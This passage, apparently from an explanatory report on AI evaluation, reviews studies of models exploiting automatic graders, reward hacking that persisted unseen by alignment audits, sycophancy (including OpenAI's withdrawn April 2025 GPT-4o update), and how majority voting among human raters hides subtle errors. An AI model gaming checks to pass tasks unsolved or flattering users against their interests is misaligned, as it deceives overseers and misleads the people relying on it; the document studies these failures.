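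Naboulsi summarizes several 2026 studies of weaknesses in automatic checks. Zhong and colleagues examined 1,968 tasks from five test collections, found that models could exploit 16% of them, and then strengthened the checking programs. Wang and colleagues found 219 flaws in ten collections of tasks for AI agents and built working exploits that passed tasks without solving them. Automatic checks have an advantage over human ones because a developer can fix a flaw in a program for every later run, although someone has to find the flaw first.

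A correct final answer can also come from a bad method. Ren and colleagues looked for solutions that reached the right answer by an invalid shortcut, such as trying every possibility or working backward from the answer. The rate was 2.2% on easy problems, 28.3% on medium ones and 37.4% on hard ones. Their detector missed 39% of the cases that experts confirmed, so the true rates are probably higher. These solutions may be fine for someone who only wants the final answer, but they are failures if the goal was to get an argument that people can use or to find out whether the model can reason.

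Qi and colleagues trained a model on 80 tasks that they knew it could exploit, and its bad behavior spread well beyond those tasks. They flagged reasoning aimed at pleasing the grader in 27% of the training episodes. Yet on the developers' automated behavioral audit and many of their standard alignment tests, the model looked as well aligned as it had before training. The experiment shows that a model can learn bad behavior from automatic checks and that other routine tests can miss it. It does not show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers chose the tasks for their weaknesses.

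### Good writing used to be a clue

People who cannot check everything look for signs of competence. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician at UCLA, told Live Science in *'Proof by intimidation'* that a terrible mathematician would also write mathematics terribly and emphasize the wrong things. "AI has broken that signal," he said, because AI systems write convincingly whether or not they are right.

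Bad writing used to be a clue that a proof was wrong, because the training and understanding that help someone write a clear proof also help them write a correct one. Suppose a journal receives 100 proofs, of which 30 are wrong, and that 24 of the wrong proofs and 7 of the correct ones are badly written. If an editor sets aside the badly written proofs, 69 are left, of which 6, or about 9%, are wrong. If AI systems now write all 100 proofs equally well and 30 are still wrong, the editor can no longer use the writing to screen them, and 30% of what is left is wrong.

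RLHF can make such clues unreliable even faster than better writing alone would, because evaluators reward the features they use as clues. The programming students looked for code that read past the end of a list, and training produced programs with fewer of those mistakes. Readers who treat citations as a sign of research will favor answers with more of them.

Good writing has never guaranteed that a proof is correct. When Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1993, the audience applauded and newspapers announced that he had solved a problem more than 350 years old. A reviewer then found a serious flaw by working through the argument, and Wiles took another year to repair it. Readers can still check an AI-written proof this way, but if they can no longer use polished writing to judge which proofs deserve that effort, they have to work through all of them.

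## Answers that please the evaluator

Polished writing can mislead any reader, but an answer can also mislead a specific person by matching what they already believe or hope to hear. Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

Suppose a tenant writes that her landlord surely can't keep her deposit over a carpet stain, and a chatbot agrees. If the law is on her side, the chatbot is correct. If not, it may have made an ordinary mistake that it would repeat to anyone, or it may have been sycophantic, meaning that it would have told the landlord the opposite. A chatbot can be polite without being sycophantic, for example by telling the tenant kindly that she will probably lose.

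One way to detect sycophancy is to keep the question the same, change what the person seems to hope for, and see whether the answer changes. This requires at least two answers, but a rater usually sees only one. The test also misses a model that praises everyone equally. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identified five main ways researchers measure sycophancy and objected that this research did not examine whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

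Expertise protects evaluators less against answers that please them than against other errors. An engineer with a mistaken belief about her own bridge design will check an answer against that belief and pass one that shares the mistake. A colleague with no stake in the design might catch the mistake even if he knows less.

### Four forms

A landlord tells a chatbot that rent control ruins housing and asks what economists have found. The chatbot lists only studies that found harm. When a tenants' organizer asks the same question, it lists only studies that found benefits. A rater who reads only one of these exchanges sees a helpful answer with accurate sources, and would have to read both to notice that the chatbot was agreeing with whoever asked.

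Another user asks how much a 3% increase adds to a monthly rent of $1,400, and the chatbot correctly answers $42. The user replies that it should be $52, and the chatbot apologizes and confirms $52. A rater who doesn't do the multiplication will miss the error and see a courteous correction.

A man pastes a short story into a chatbot, mentions that he spent a year on it, and asks whether it is ready for publishers. The chatbot praises its distinctive voice and tells him to send it out. This looks like encouragement to a rater, who can't easily say that the praise is excessive because there is no agreed standard for short stories. If the rater is the author, he also has a strong motive to believe the praise.

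A woman might tell a chatbot that she read her flatmate's messages because he had been acting strangely, and ask whether that was wrong. If the chatbot says she was right to trust her instincts, a rater who hears only her side sees empathy. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) describes a real case in which someone had hung bags of trash on a tree because a park had no bins. The most popular reply on Reddit said that visitors should take their trash home, but GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

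### Early measurements

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to like it. When a user asked "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user suggested a wrong answer. When a user attributed a poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error in their analysis, although they could name the right poet when asked.

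To find out whether human ratings encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from the public HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 labeled each pair of answers for 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected an answer's chance of being preferred by raters. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors, though no feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also helped, and it conflicts with matching the user's beliefs only when the user is wrong.

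The researchers then wrote replies to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used for Claude 2 preferred a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception over a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred corrections that explained the error to the agreeable reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the agreeable reply 45% of the time. Crowd workers also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers did not hold the misconceptions, so this last result is evidence about persuasive errors more than about flattery.

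Training Claude 2 with a reward model had mixed effects. Biased feedback and repeated misattributions increased, but the model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 saved versions of models from five families in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Dropping an answer when the user objected was largely absent before post-training but present in every version after it. Post-training also includes imitation of good answers, so this result does not show that human ratings are the cause. When the user suggested a different answer, most post-trained models dropped answers they were confident in as often as ones they were unsure of.

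### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the updated model flattered people. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published on May 2, gives details of the training and testing.

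OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks of ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

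The new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests. The company also ran an A/B test, comparing the clicks, choices and usage of a small number of users who had the model with those of other users. Those who had it seemed to like it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favorable test results and launched the model.

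The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report, says users complained that the model had become obsequious. Willison (2025), a software blogger, heard from several journalists who wanted to cover the problem. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

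OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block a launch over behavior or personality problems even when A/B test results look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, consider a trial phase for volunteers, and base training more heavily on long-term satisfaction.

The failure was recognizable, since the public noticed it almost at once. OpenAI found a cause and reversed the update, so repeated fixing worked in this case. But the fixing began only after the release and depended on the failure being easy to notice. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching it because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up clicks and then counted thumbs-up clicks in the test. Behavior that earned undeserved approval in training would probably earn it again.

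It is harder to explain why the test users liked a model that the public complained about. Perhaps the complaints came from a minority whose objections were hidden by the test's average. People may also have noticed the flattery only when they compared conversations online and found the chatbot was calling everyone's ideas brilliant. OpenAI published no figures from the test, so outsiders cannot tell.

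### How often newer models do it

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured all four forms in GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. They compared its default behavior with its behavior when instructed to be more accurate or more agreeable.

| Measure | Told to put accuracy first | No special instruction | Told to agree and validate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user's view on language-technology questions (50% is neutral) | 54.8% | 71.7% | 89.5% |
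| Gives the correct answer after repeated challenges | 81.9% | 59.6% | 8.7% |
| Gives warmer feedback if the user likes the work (50% is neutral) | 65.2% | 94.7% | 90.4% |
| Clears both sides when each describes the same conflict | 19.4% | 24.6% | 62.7% |

Without pressure from a user, every version correctly answered between 53% and 54.3% of a set of general-knowledge questions. The instructions therefore changed how the model used its knowledge, not how much it knew. When giving feedback, the default model was at least as biased as the version that Naveed and Fain had told to please people.

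The rates depend heavily on the test. When the user merely questioned an answer, the versions changed it incorrectly in only 4.2% to 15.4% of cases. The last row has a weakness too, because in some conflicts neither side has done anything wrong.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy in advice, where it is harder to check. They measured how often 11 models endorsed what the person seeking advice had done or planned to do. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose posters the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful, dishonest or illegal actions.

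On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and Cheng and colleagues report that the models did so 48% more. Their headline figure of 49% appears to be the average of the gaps on the three collections, which were 48, 51 and 47. If so, the gaps are in percentage points, and the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the advice questions. This counts only answers that clearly took a side, 885 of the 3,027 for the typical model, though the researchers got similar results when they counted the others.

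Cheng and colleagues ran these tests between March and August 2025, according to a 2025 preprint of the study, on models that included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. They used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, before the update that OpenAI withdrew. That version praised the person who hung trash on a tree, so the behavior people complained about after the update was an extreme case of something the model was already doing.

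### What flattery does to people's judgment

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be wrong in a conflict, then read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot instructed to side with or against them. The table gives the estimated effect of the supportive version, in points on a seven-point scale.

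| Participants' rating | Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, reply labeled human or AI (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I am willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| The reply was of high quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| I would use it again for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

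People therefore preferred the advice that made them more sure of themselves. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. A warm tone had no detectable effect on these judgments, which helps distinguish sycophancy from politeness. "So it's really about what the AI tells you about your actions," Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, said in ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*.

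Participants called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one. Telling them that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its influence on them.

The critical chatbot, however, was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable," and there was no neutral version. The effects therefore measure the difference between support and condemnation, and condemnation may account for some of it. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some of the people who became less willing to apologize may have had nothing to apologize for. The evidence of harm is stronger for the imagined conflicts, where the Reddit verdict roughly indicates who was at fault.

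*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) used a neutral chatbot that presented several points of view without taking a side. It found that sycophantic AI makes dealing with other people feel more effortful and less rewarding over time.

Naveed and Fain's user studies suggest a smaller effect on judgment. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should be standard, with one of their versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Participants rated the accuracy-first version 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. They did not rate the extra-agreeable versions significantly higher than the default, perhaps because the default was already agreeable enough. Participants changed their opinions about equally often with every version, in roughly 37% of discussions. Their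 confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% with the default.

In a second study, 198 people revised emails using the chatbot's feedback. An AI grader rated the final emails about equal in quality whichever version had given the feedback, but the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference. People may also have rated the accuracy-first version lower for a colder manner, since the instructions changed how the model spoke as well as how much it agreed. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so they did not show that people prefer wrong answers.

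Like paltering, sycophancy can mislead people without any false statements. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers, which was that they were even. Suppose someone guesses "multiples of four" but thinks "even numbers" is equally likely. A sycophantic chatbot offers examples that fit the guess, such as 8, 20, 36, 12 and 44, which also fit the real rule. Half of all even numbers are multiples of four, so any given multiple of four is twice as likely to turn up if the guess is right. Someone who takes the examples for a random sample of numbers that fit the rule should double the odds on the guess each time, which makes them about 97% sure after five. If the five examples had been chosen at random from the even numbers, at least one would have refuted the guess about 97% of the time.

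In the experiment, 29.5% of the people who saw random examples found the rule, nearly five times the share among those who used an ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot's effect was indistinguishable from that of a chatbot instructed to confirm people's guesses.

### Whether a satisfied user has been failed

A flattering answer does not always fail the person who likes it. Some people want encouragement, know they are getting it, and benefit. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of what ChatGPT users posted about its flattery, found people who valued the validation, including some who used the chatbot as an accessible form of therapy. Others complained that constant validation leads people to cut themselves off from friends who disagree with them.

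The objection is strongest against researchers who treat all agreeable answers as failures. It is weaker if approval in the moment differs from approval on reflection. The man who wanted to know whether his story was ready for publishers may like the answer today but feel cheated after thirty rejections, or when he learns that the chatbot says the same about every story. Someone who shared a story only to celebrate finishing it would probably still be glad of the praise. A thumbs-up recorded on the day can't distinguish these two cases.

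Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted in AI. But their own participants gave lower ratings to the more accurate version of the chatbot. People may want truth less than they say, or the participants may have disliked how the chatbot delivered it.

OpenAI has promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, but its post does not explain how the company would measure it. Continued use is a poor measure, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were more willing to return to the chatbot that had flattered them. Asking people again a week later may not be much better. If a chatbot has convinced someone that they were right to read a flatmate's messages, they will probably still believe it and so still think the advice was good. A later rating would be more informative if the person had learned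 something in the meantime, for example by hearing the flatmate's side.

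## How averaging disagreement hides subtle failures

An answer that fools one person by flattering them may not fool someone else, so asking several people to judge it is an obvious safeguard. When they disagree, as they often do, the developer usually takes the majority verdict as the single label and treats the dissenters as mistaken.

Suppose four out of five raters approve a lease summary. The fifth could have objected for any of these reasons.

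| Why the rater objected | Example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | She clicked the wrong button | Collect more votes |
| Unclear instructions | She thought a summary had to mention every clause | Rewrite the instructions |
| Different values | She thinks summaries should warn tenants about unfair terms, and the others want them neutral | Decide whose view to follow, or offer both |
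| She noticed something | The notice period is wrong | Correct the label |

Only the slip is noise in the ordinary sense. A majority vote records "approved" in all four cases.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) separate the first three reasons and propose similar remedies. They studied 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user had written, although they were asked to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, and the instructions did not settle whether changing the subject was acceptable.

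One reply suggested tea for a cough. Raters with college degrees marked it unsafe, while those with a high school education or less accepted it. The votes alone don't show whether the graduates were more cautious about medical advice or knew something the others did not.

### Five raters and one subtle error

Suppose a summary gets the notice period wrong and each rater independently has a 20% chance of catching the error. The chance that exactly k of five raters catch it is C(5, k) · 0.2^k · 0.8^(5−k), where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters from five.

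| Raters who notice | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 32.8% | 41.0% | 20.5% | 5.1% | 0.6% | 0.03% |

Suppose five raters independently judge an output, and each has a 20% chance of noticing a subtle error. A majority of three or more catches it only about 6% of the time, less often than one rater working alone. At least one of the five notices it 67% of the time, so in most cases somebody objects and is outvoted. Adding raters makes a majority less likely to catch the error. With 25 raters, at least one notices it 99.6% of the time, but a majority notices it only about once in 2,700 cases.

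The same arithmetic gives the best argument for majority voting. If each rater has an 80% chance of noticing an error, the majority catches it 94% of the time.

Majority voting also protects against false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 summaries contain the subtle error, and each rater mistakenly objects to 5% of the sound ones. At least one rater will object to about 34 flawed summaries and 215 sound ones, while a majority will object to about 3 flawed summaries and 1 sound one. Rejecting every summary that any rater objects to would discard many sound ones, but a single objection is a good reason to check a summary again. An expert who checked only the 249 disputed summaries would find 34 of the 50 errors with a quarter of the effort of checking all 1,000.

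Dissent cannot reveal an unrecognizable failure. All five raters would approve it, and the developer would see perfect agreement.

### What happens to a split vote in training

The table shows what different ways of handling votes would do with 100 summaries that contain the subtle error.

| Rule | Recorded as good | Recorded as flawed | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 94 | 6 | 0 |
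| Keep only unanimous verdicts | 33 | 0 | 67 |
| Send every disputed summary to an expert who recognizes the error | 33 | 67 | 0 |

When developers try to improve data quality by keeping only unanimous verdicts, every flawed summary left in the data is one that fooled all five raters. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because annotators could not agree on the better output. The public version of HelpSteer2, a widely used preference dataset, also leaves out items with high disagreement.

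Dropping disputed items makes sense when people are choosing almost at random. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters who had called one response only slightly better chose the same response again in 17 of 29 cases three days later. But weak preferences can contain information. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that the 20% of comparisons with the weakest preferences harmed the reward model. Reversing the recorded choices in such comparisons improved the model's results on a separate validation set, and removing the original choices would not by itself explain that improvement.

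A developer can also keep every vote. Suppose raters compare a fluent summary that has the wrong notice period with a clumsier one that is correct, and a share q of them prefer the fluent one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score difference that best fits the votes is

r_fluent − r_correct = ln(q / (1 − q)).

A 4–1 vote gives a score difference of 1.39, and a 3–2 vote gives only 0.41, so the scores still partly reflect how much the raters disagreed. But the next stage of training can remove that information. In the idealized version of RLHF, with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model, training multiplies the odds of the higher-scored answer by e^(difference/β). If the two summaries start out equally likely and β is 0.2, a 3–2 vote leads the model to give the flawed summary 88% of the time, and a 4–1 vote leads it to do so 99.9% of the time, even though one rater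 in five preferred the other summary.

Real reward models reflect less of the raters' disagreement than the formula suggests. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained several models on HelpSteer2 and on MultiPref, where four people judged each pair of answers. One model, trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, predicted scores on a five-point scale. Its scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points on average when raters agreed on a winner, and by 1.34 when raters strongly preferred opposite answers. Even models trained on every individual vote did slightly worse than chance at using score differences to tell pairs that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on.

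This probably happens because a reward model learns patterns across thousands of comparisons and does not store the vote on each one. If it cannot detect that a notice period is wrong, it will learn from features it can detect, such as clear headings and a confident tone.

### How often raters disagree, and why

According to Wu, Anthropic's researchers agreed about 63% of the time with the raters behind HH-RLHF, the company's 2022 preference dataset. When Wu showed comparisons from that dataset to 50 new people, they agreed with the recorded choice only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained in-house annotators and members of the public agreed on 70% of 209 items. They chose opposite winners on only 4.5%, so they mostly disagreed about whether either answer was better.

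More recent figures are not much higher. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement between human annotators. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Agreement was higher on law (a kappa of 0.50, where 0 means chance-level agreement) than on the arts (0.35). These collections use different tasks, so the figures do not show a trend.

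The research-report study treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit for a model trained on these labels and attributes most of its own model's remaining errors to ambiguous pairs. But a model that always sided with the majority of the three experts would exceed this limit, matching about 86% of their individual votes. Calling the disputed pairs ambiguous without checking them is also risky, because a pair can look ambiguous when one expert found a mistake that the other two overlooked.

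High agreement can also mislead. On one question in *PairPref* (2026), two annotators agreed on 97.75% of the items. Both gave nearly every item the same verdict, so they would have agreed on 97.77% even if they had assigned their few exceptions at random. Failures in a mostly reliable AI system are also rare, so raters can miss most of them and still agree on nearly every item.

Zhang and colleagues read examples from the two collections to find out why people disagreed. Raters clearly disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The table gives the share of these disagreements that involved each cause, and a disagreement can have several causes.

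| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request, with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Matters of taste, such as the style of a poem | 14% | 22% |
| Invented facts and other errors | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |

Most of this disagreement concerns style, which supports Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that it reflects real differences between people. The row on errors is more relevant to missed failures. Multiplying the shares (39% × 14% and 24% × 24%) suggests that in about one in eighteen comparisons, raters split partly because an answer contained an error that some of them missed or thought unimportant. This is a rough estimate from small samples, and it excludes errors that everyone missed.

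Evaluators may disagree about some pairs because the two answers differ little in quality. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to label the answers in HH-RLHF as helpful or harmless, and it found no difference between the two answers in 73% of the pairs. A reward model trained on HH-RLHF gave a higher score to the answer people had rejected in 26% of the pairs. GPT-4 Turbo tended to agree with the reward model in those cases, so some of the recorded human choices may have been mistakes.

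Differences in values produce other patterns in the ratings. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts that raters had labeled as hateful, offensive or neither. The raters had also marked the words that justified their labels. When they split over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, most pairs of raters who chose different labels had marked largely the same words, and some had marked exactly the same ones. These raters had evidently read the post but set different thresholds for calling it hateful. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites earlier work in which such disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings.

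The words raters mark could also help identify the rater who noticed something. If only the dissenter marks the notice clause, the developer knows which clause to check.

### Random error and shared error

Collecting more votes reduces random errors but not errors that raters share. Suppose 80% of all potential raters would prefer a fluent summary that gives the wrong notice period to a correct one. With ten votes, the standard error of the estimated share is about 13 percentage points, and with 1,000 votes it is about 1.3. The extra votes make the developer more certain of the raters' preference, even though that preference is mistaken.

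Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could lead raters to make the same errors. Raters who spend long shifts reading distressing material might start to favor answers that offer immediate reassurance. They present no data showing that this happens. Most public evidence of strain is about workers who moderate harmful content, and much less is about people who compare chatbot answers.

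Their analysis applies to any cause of shared error. If the cause pushes most raters in one direction, the error survives averaging even when each person judges independently. If the raters' errors are also correlated, extra votes add less information than independent votes would. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent votes is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of raters and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of only 0.1, 100 raters are equivalent to about nine independent ones.

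The errors of raters who seem careless may not be random. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person had scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer to help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. A majority vote can do without that person's scores. But in a collection of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

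It is not clear that the new verdicts were better. A rater who calls nearly every request extremely harmful will be very consistent, so part of the link between consistency and severity may come from how Ghafouri and colleagues measured it. Still, their study shows that choosing which raters to trust can change what a model learns to treat as harmful.

Experiments on reward models fit the distinction between random and shared error. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reversed randomly chosen labels in four preference collections and found reward models fairly robust to the change. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 0.804 on a standard test with a quarter of its labels randomly corrupted, 0.757 with half, and 0.722 with three quarters. The remaining good labels were consistent with one another, so the model could still learn from them. When all the labels were random,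 it learned almost nothing, scoring 0.532 where guessing gives about 0.5. Random errors also affect language models trained on preferences. In *ROPO* (2024), their win rates fell as the share of wrong labels rose.

Which labels are wrong matters as much as how many are wrong. When Wu reversed the 30% of HH-RLHF labels on the clearest comparisons, the reward model's preferred answer changed in 23% of cases. Reversing the 30% on the closest comparisons changed it in 40%, close to the 44% from reversing half of all labels at random. Subtle failures tend to produce close comparisons, because the flawed answer looks nearly as good as the correct one.

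Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each request. With half the labels reversed, the chosen answers were no better than random picks. Yet the reward model's scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady progress.

Some shared errors are harmless. *Beyond Binary Preferences* also shifted ratings systematically, as if raters were consistently generous or strict. Performance barely changed, as one would expect if the shift affects both answers in a comparison about equally. But an error that favors fluent answers over correct ones can change which answer wins.

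Evidence is mixed on how much it harms training when a program checks answers against a key that is partly wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of error, with measurable losses in mathematics at error rates of 20% to 30%. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found results close to normal at error rates up to 30% in most settings, though tolerance varied greatly with the model and subject. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) argues that the structure of a supervisor's mistakes matters as well as their number, and suggests that the effect may depend on how easily the model can imitate them. Mistaken clicks have no pattern to imitate, but a model can imitate an evaluator's habit of approving every confident summary without checking the notice period.

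### Remedies and what they cost

Developers often correct for labeling errors by assuming that a known share of labels is reversed at random. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) bases a training method on this assumption. If a share ε of labels is reversed and raters prefer an answer with observed frequency Q, the corrected frequency is (Q − ε) / (1 − 2ε). With an error rate of 10%, an 80–20 split becomes 87.5–12.5. This improves the label if the dissenters clicked the wrong button, but makes it worse if they noticed an error the majority missed, such as a wrong notice period.

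A developer who gives more weight to reliable raters can end up penalizing the best one if they measure reliability by agreement with the majority. Suppose 10 of 100 summaries contain a subtle error. One specialist notices 80% of these errors, and four other raters each notice 5%. Each of the five also mistakenly objects to 1% of the sound summaries.

| | Agreement with the majority | Agreement with gold labels |
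|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 91% | 97% |
| Each other rater | 99% | 90% |

The specialist looks like the worst of the five raters until someone compares the verdicts with gold labels. The developer can also use gold labels to estimate how often each rater catches errors and how often each raises false alarms. Given those rates, a summary that four raters accept and only the specialist rejects has an 88% chance of being flawed. This method requires gold labels that include subtle errors, which somebody first has to find.

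Checking whether raters agree with themselves takes less work because it needs only repeated questions. It can expose random clicking, but a rater who always overlooks notice periods will pass. Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' personal characteristics did little to predict inconsistency, so developers cannot easily screen for it when hiring. It is still unclear whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters produces better reward models.

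Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict both the average score and how widely people's scores would vary around it. These models chose the preferred answer as accurately as ordinary ones (66.4% against 66.3% on MultiPref) and were better at identifying pairs that raters disagreed on. They scored 0.62 at this on MultiPref, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another design reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2.

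Training these models requires several ratings per pair, but the finished model can estimate disagreement on new pairs without more raters. A wide spread shows only that people are likely to disagree, not who is right. Zhang and colleagues suggest using these models to remove divisive questions from tests of AI systems. That is reasonable when people disagree about how long an answer should be, but it could also remove questions on which a few raters would have caught an error.

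Medicine has long sent disputed cases to experts. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) studied photographs of the retina, in which early signs of diabetic eye disease can be tiny. They note that specialists usually think the best way to set a reference answer is to discuss a case until everyone agrees, and they compared this method with other ways of settling disagreements.

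Collecting five ratings per summary and sending the disputed ones to an expert is expensive for ordinary training data. At $1.75 in wages per judgment, rating 1,000 summaries once costs $1,750, and rating them five times costs $8,750. If an expert check costs $10, checking the 249 disputed summaries in the earlier example adds about $2,500. The developer spends more than six times as much and finds 34 of the 50 errors, instead of the 10 that a single rater would catch.

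The other 16 errors are among the 751 summaries that nobody disputed, so no expert sees them unless the developer also sends a random sample of undisputed summaries. Experts may also fail to settle the dispute. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), mental health specialists disagreed about the safety of AI replies because they worked from different professional frameworks.

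A rater's written reason, such as "the lease says three months", gives the developer something to check. Oesterling and colleagues argue that asking for explanations adds a lot of work and that people often cannot report accurately how they reached a decision. Wu's experiment, in which people failed to notice 91% of secretly swapped choices, supports the second point. One participant chose an answer that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet.

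Asking raters to mark the passage that decided their vote may avoid both problems. When CH-Wang and colleagues timed annotators, marking added only about half a minute per comparison. Raters can invent a reason for marking a passage too, but someone else can check the lease to see whether the marked notice period is wrong.

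## Correct answers that evaluators reject

A rater can also reject a correct answer. This is a wrongful rejection, the reverse of a missed failure. Suppose a rater marks the notice period in a lease summary as wrong because the summary says two months and the notice clause in the lease says three. If an amendment on the last page shortened the period to two months, the summary is right, and changing it would introduce an error.

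Reviewers can always miss fewer failures by rejecting more answers, but if they reject whatever looks strange, they will also discard good work, including answers better than their own. Programs also reject correct answers when they apply a test or answer key that a person wrote too narrowly.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a reviewer thinks an answer has a probability p of being right. If a missed failure costs M and a wrongful rejection costs W, accepting the answer is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) · M is less than p · W, or equivalently when

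p > M / (M + W).

If accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one are equally bad, the reviewer should accept any answer that is more likely right than wrong. If accepting a wrong answer is nine times as bad, the reviewer should accept only answers that are more than 90% likely to be right.

The next table shows how different cutoffs affect 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right. The reviewer gives each answer a suspicion score and rejects those above the cutoff. The scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for right answers and on 1.5 for wrong ones.

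| Cutoff | Missed failures (of 200) | Wrongful rejections (of 800) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 138 | 18 |
| 1.5 | 100 | 53 |
| 1.0 | 62 | 127 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 247 |
| 0 | 13 | 400 |

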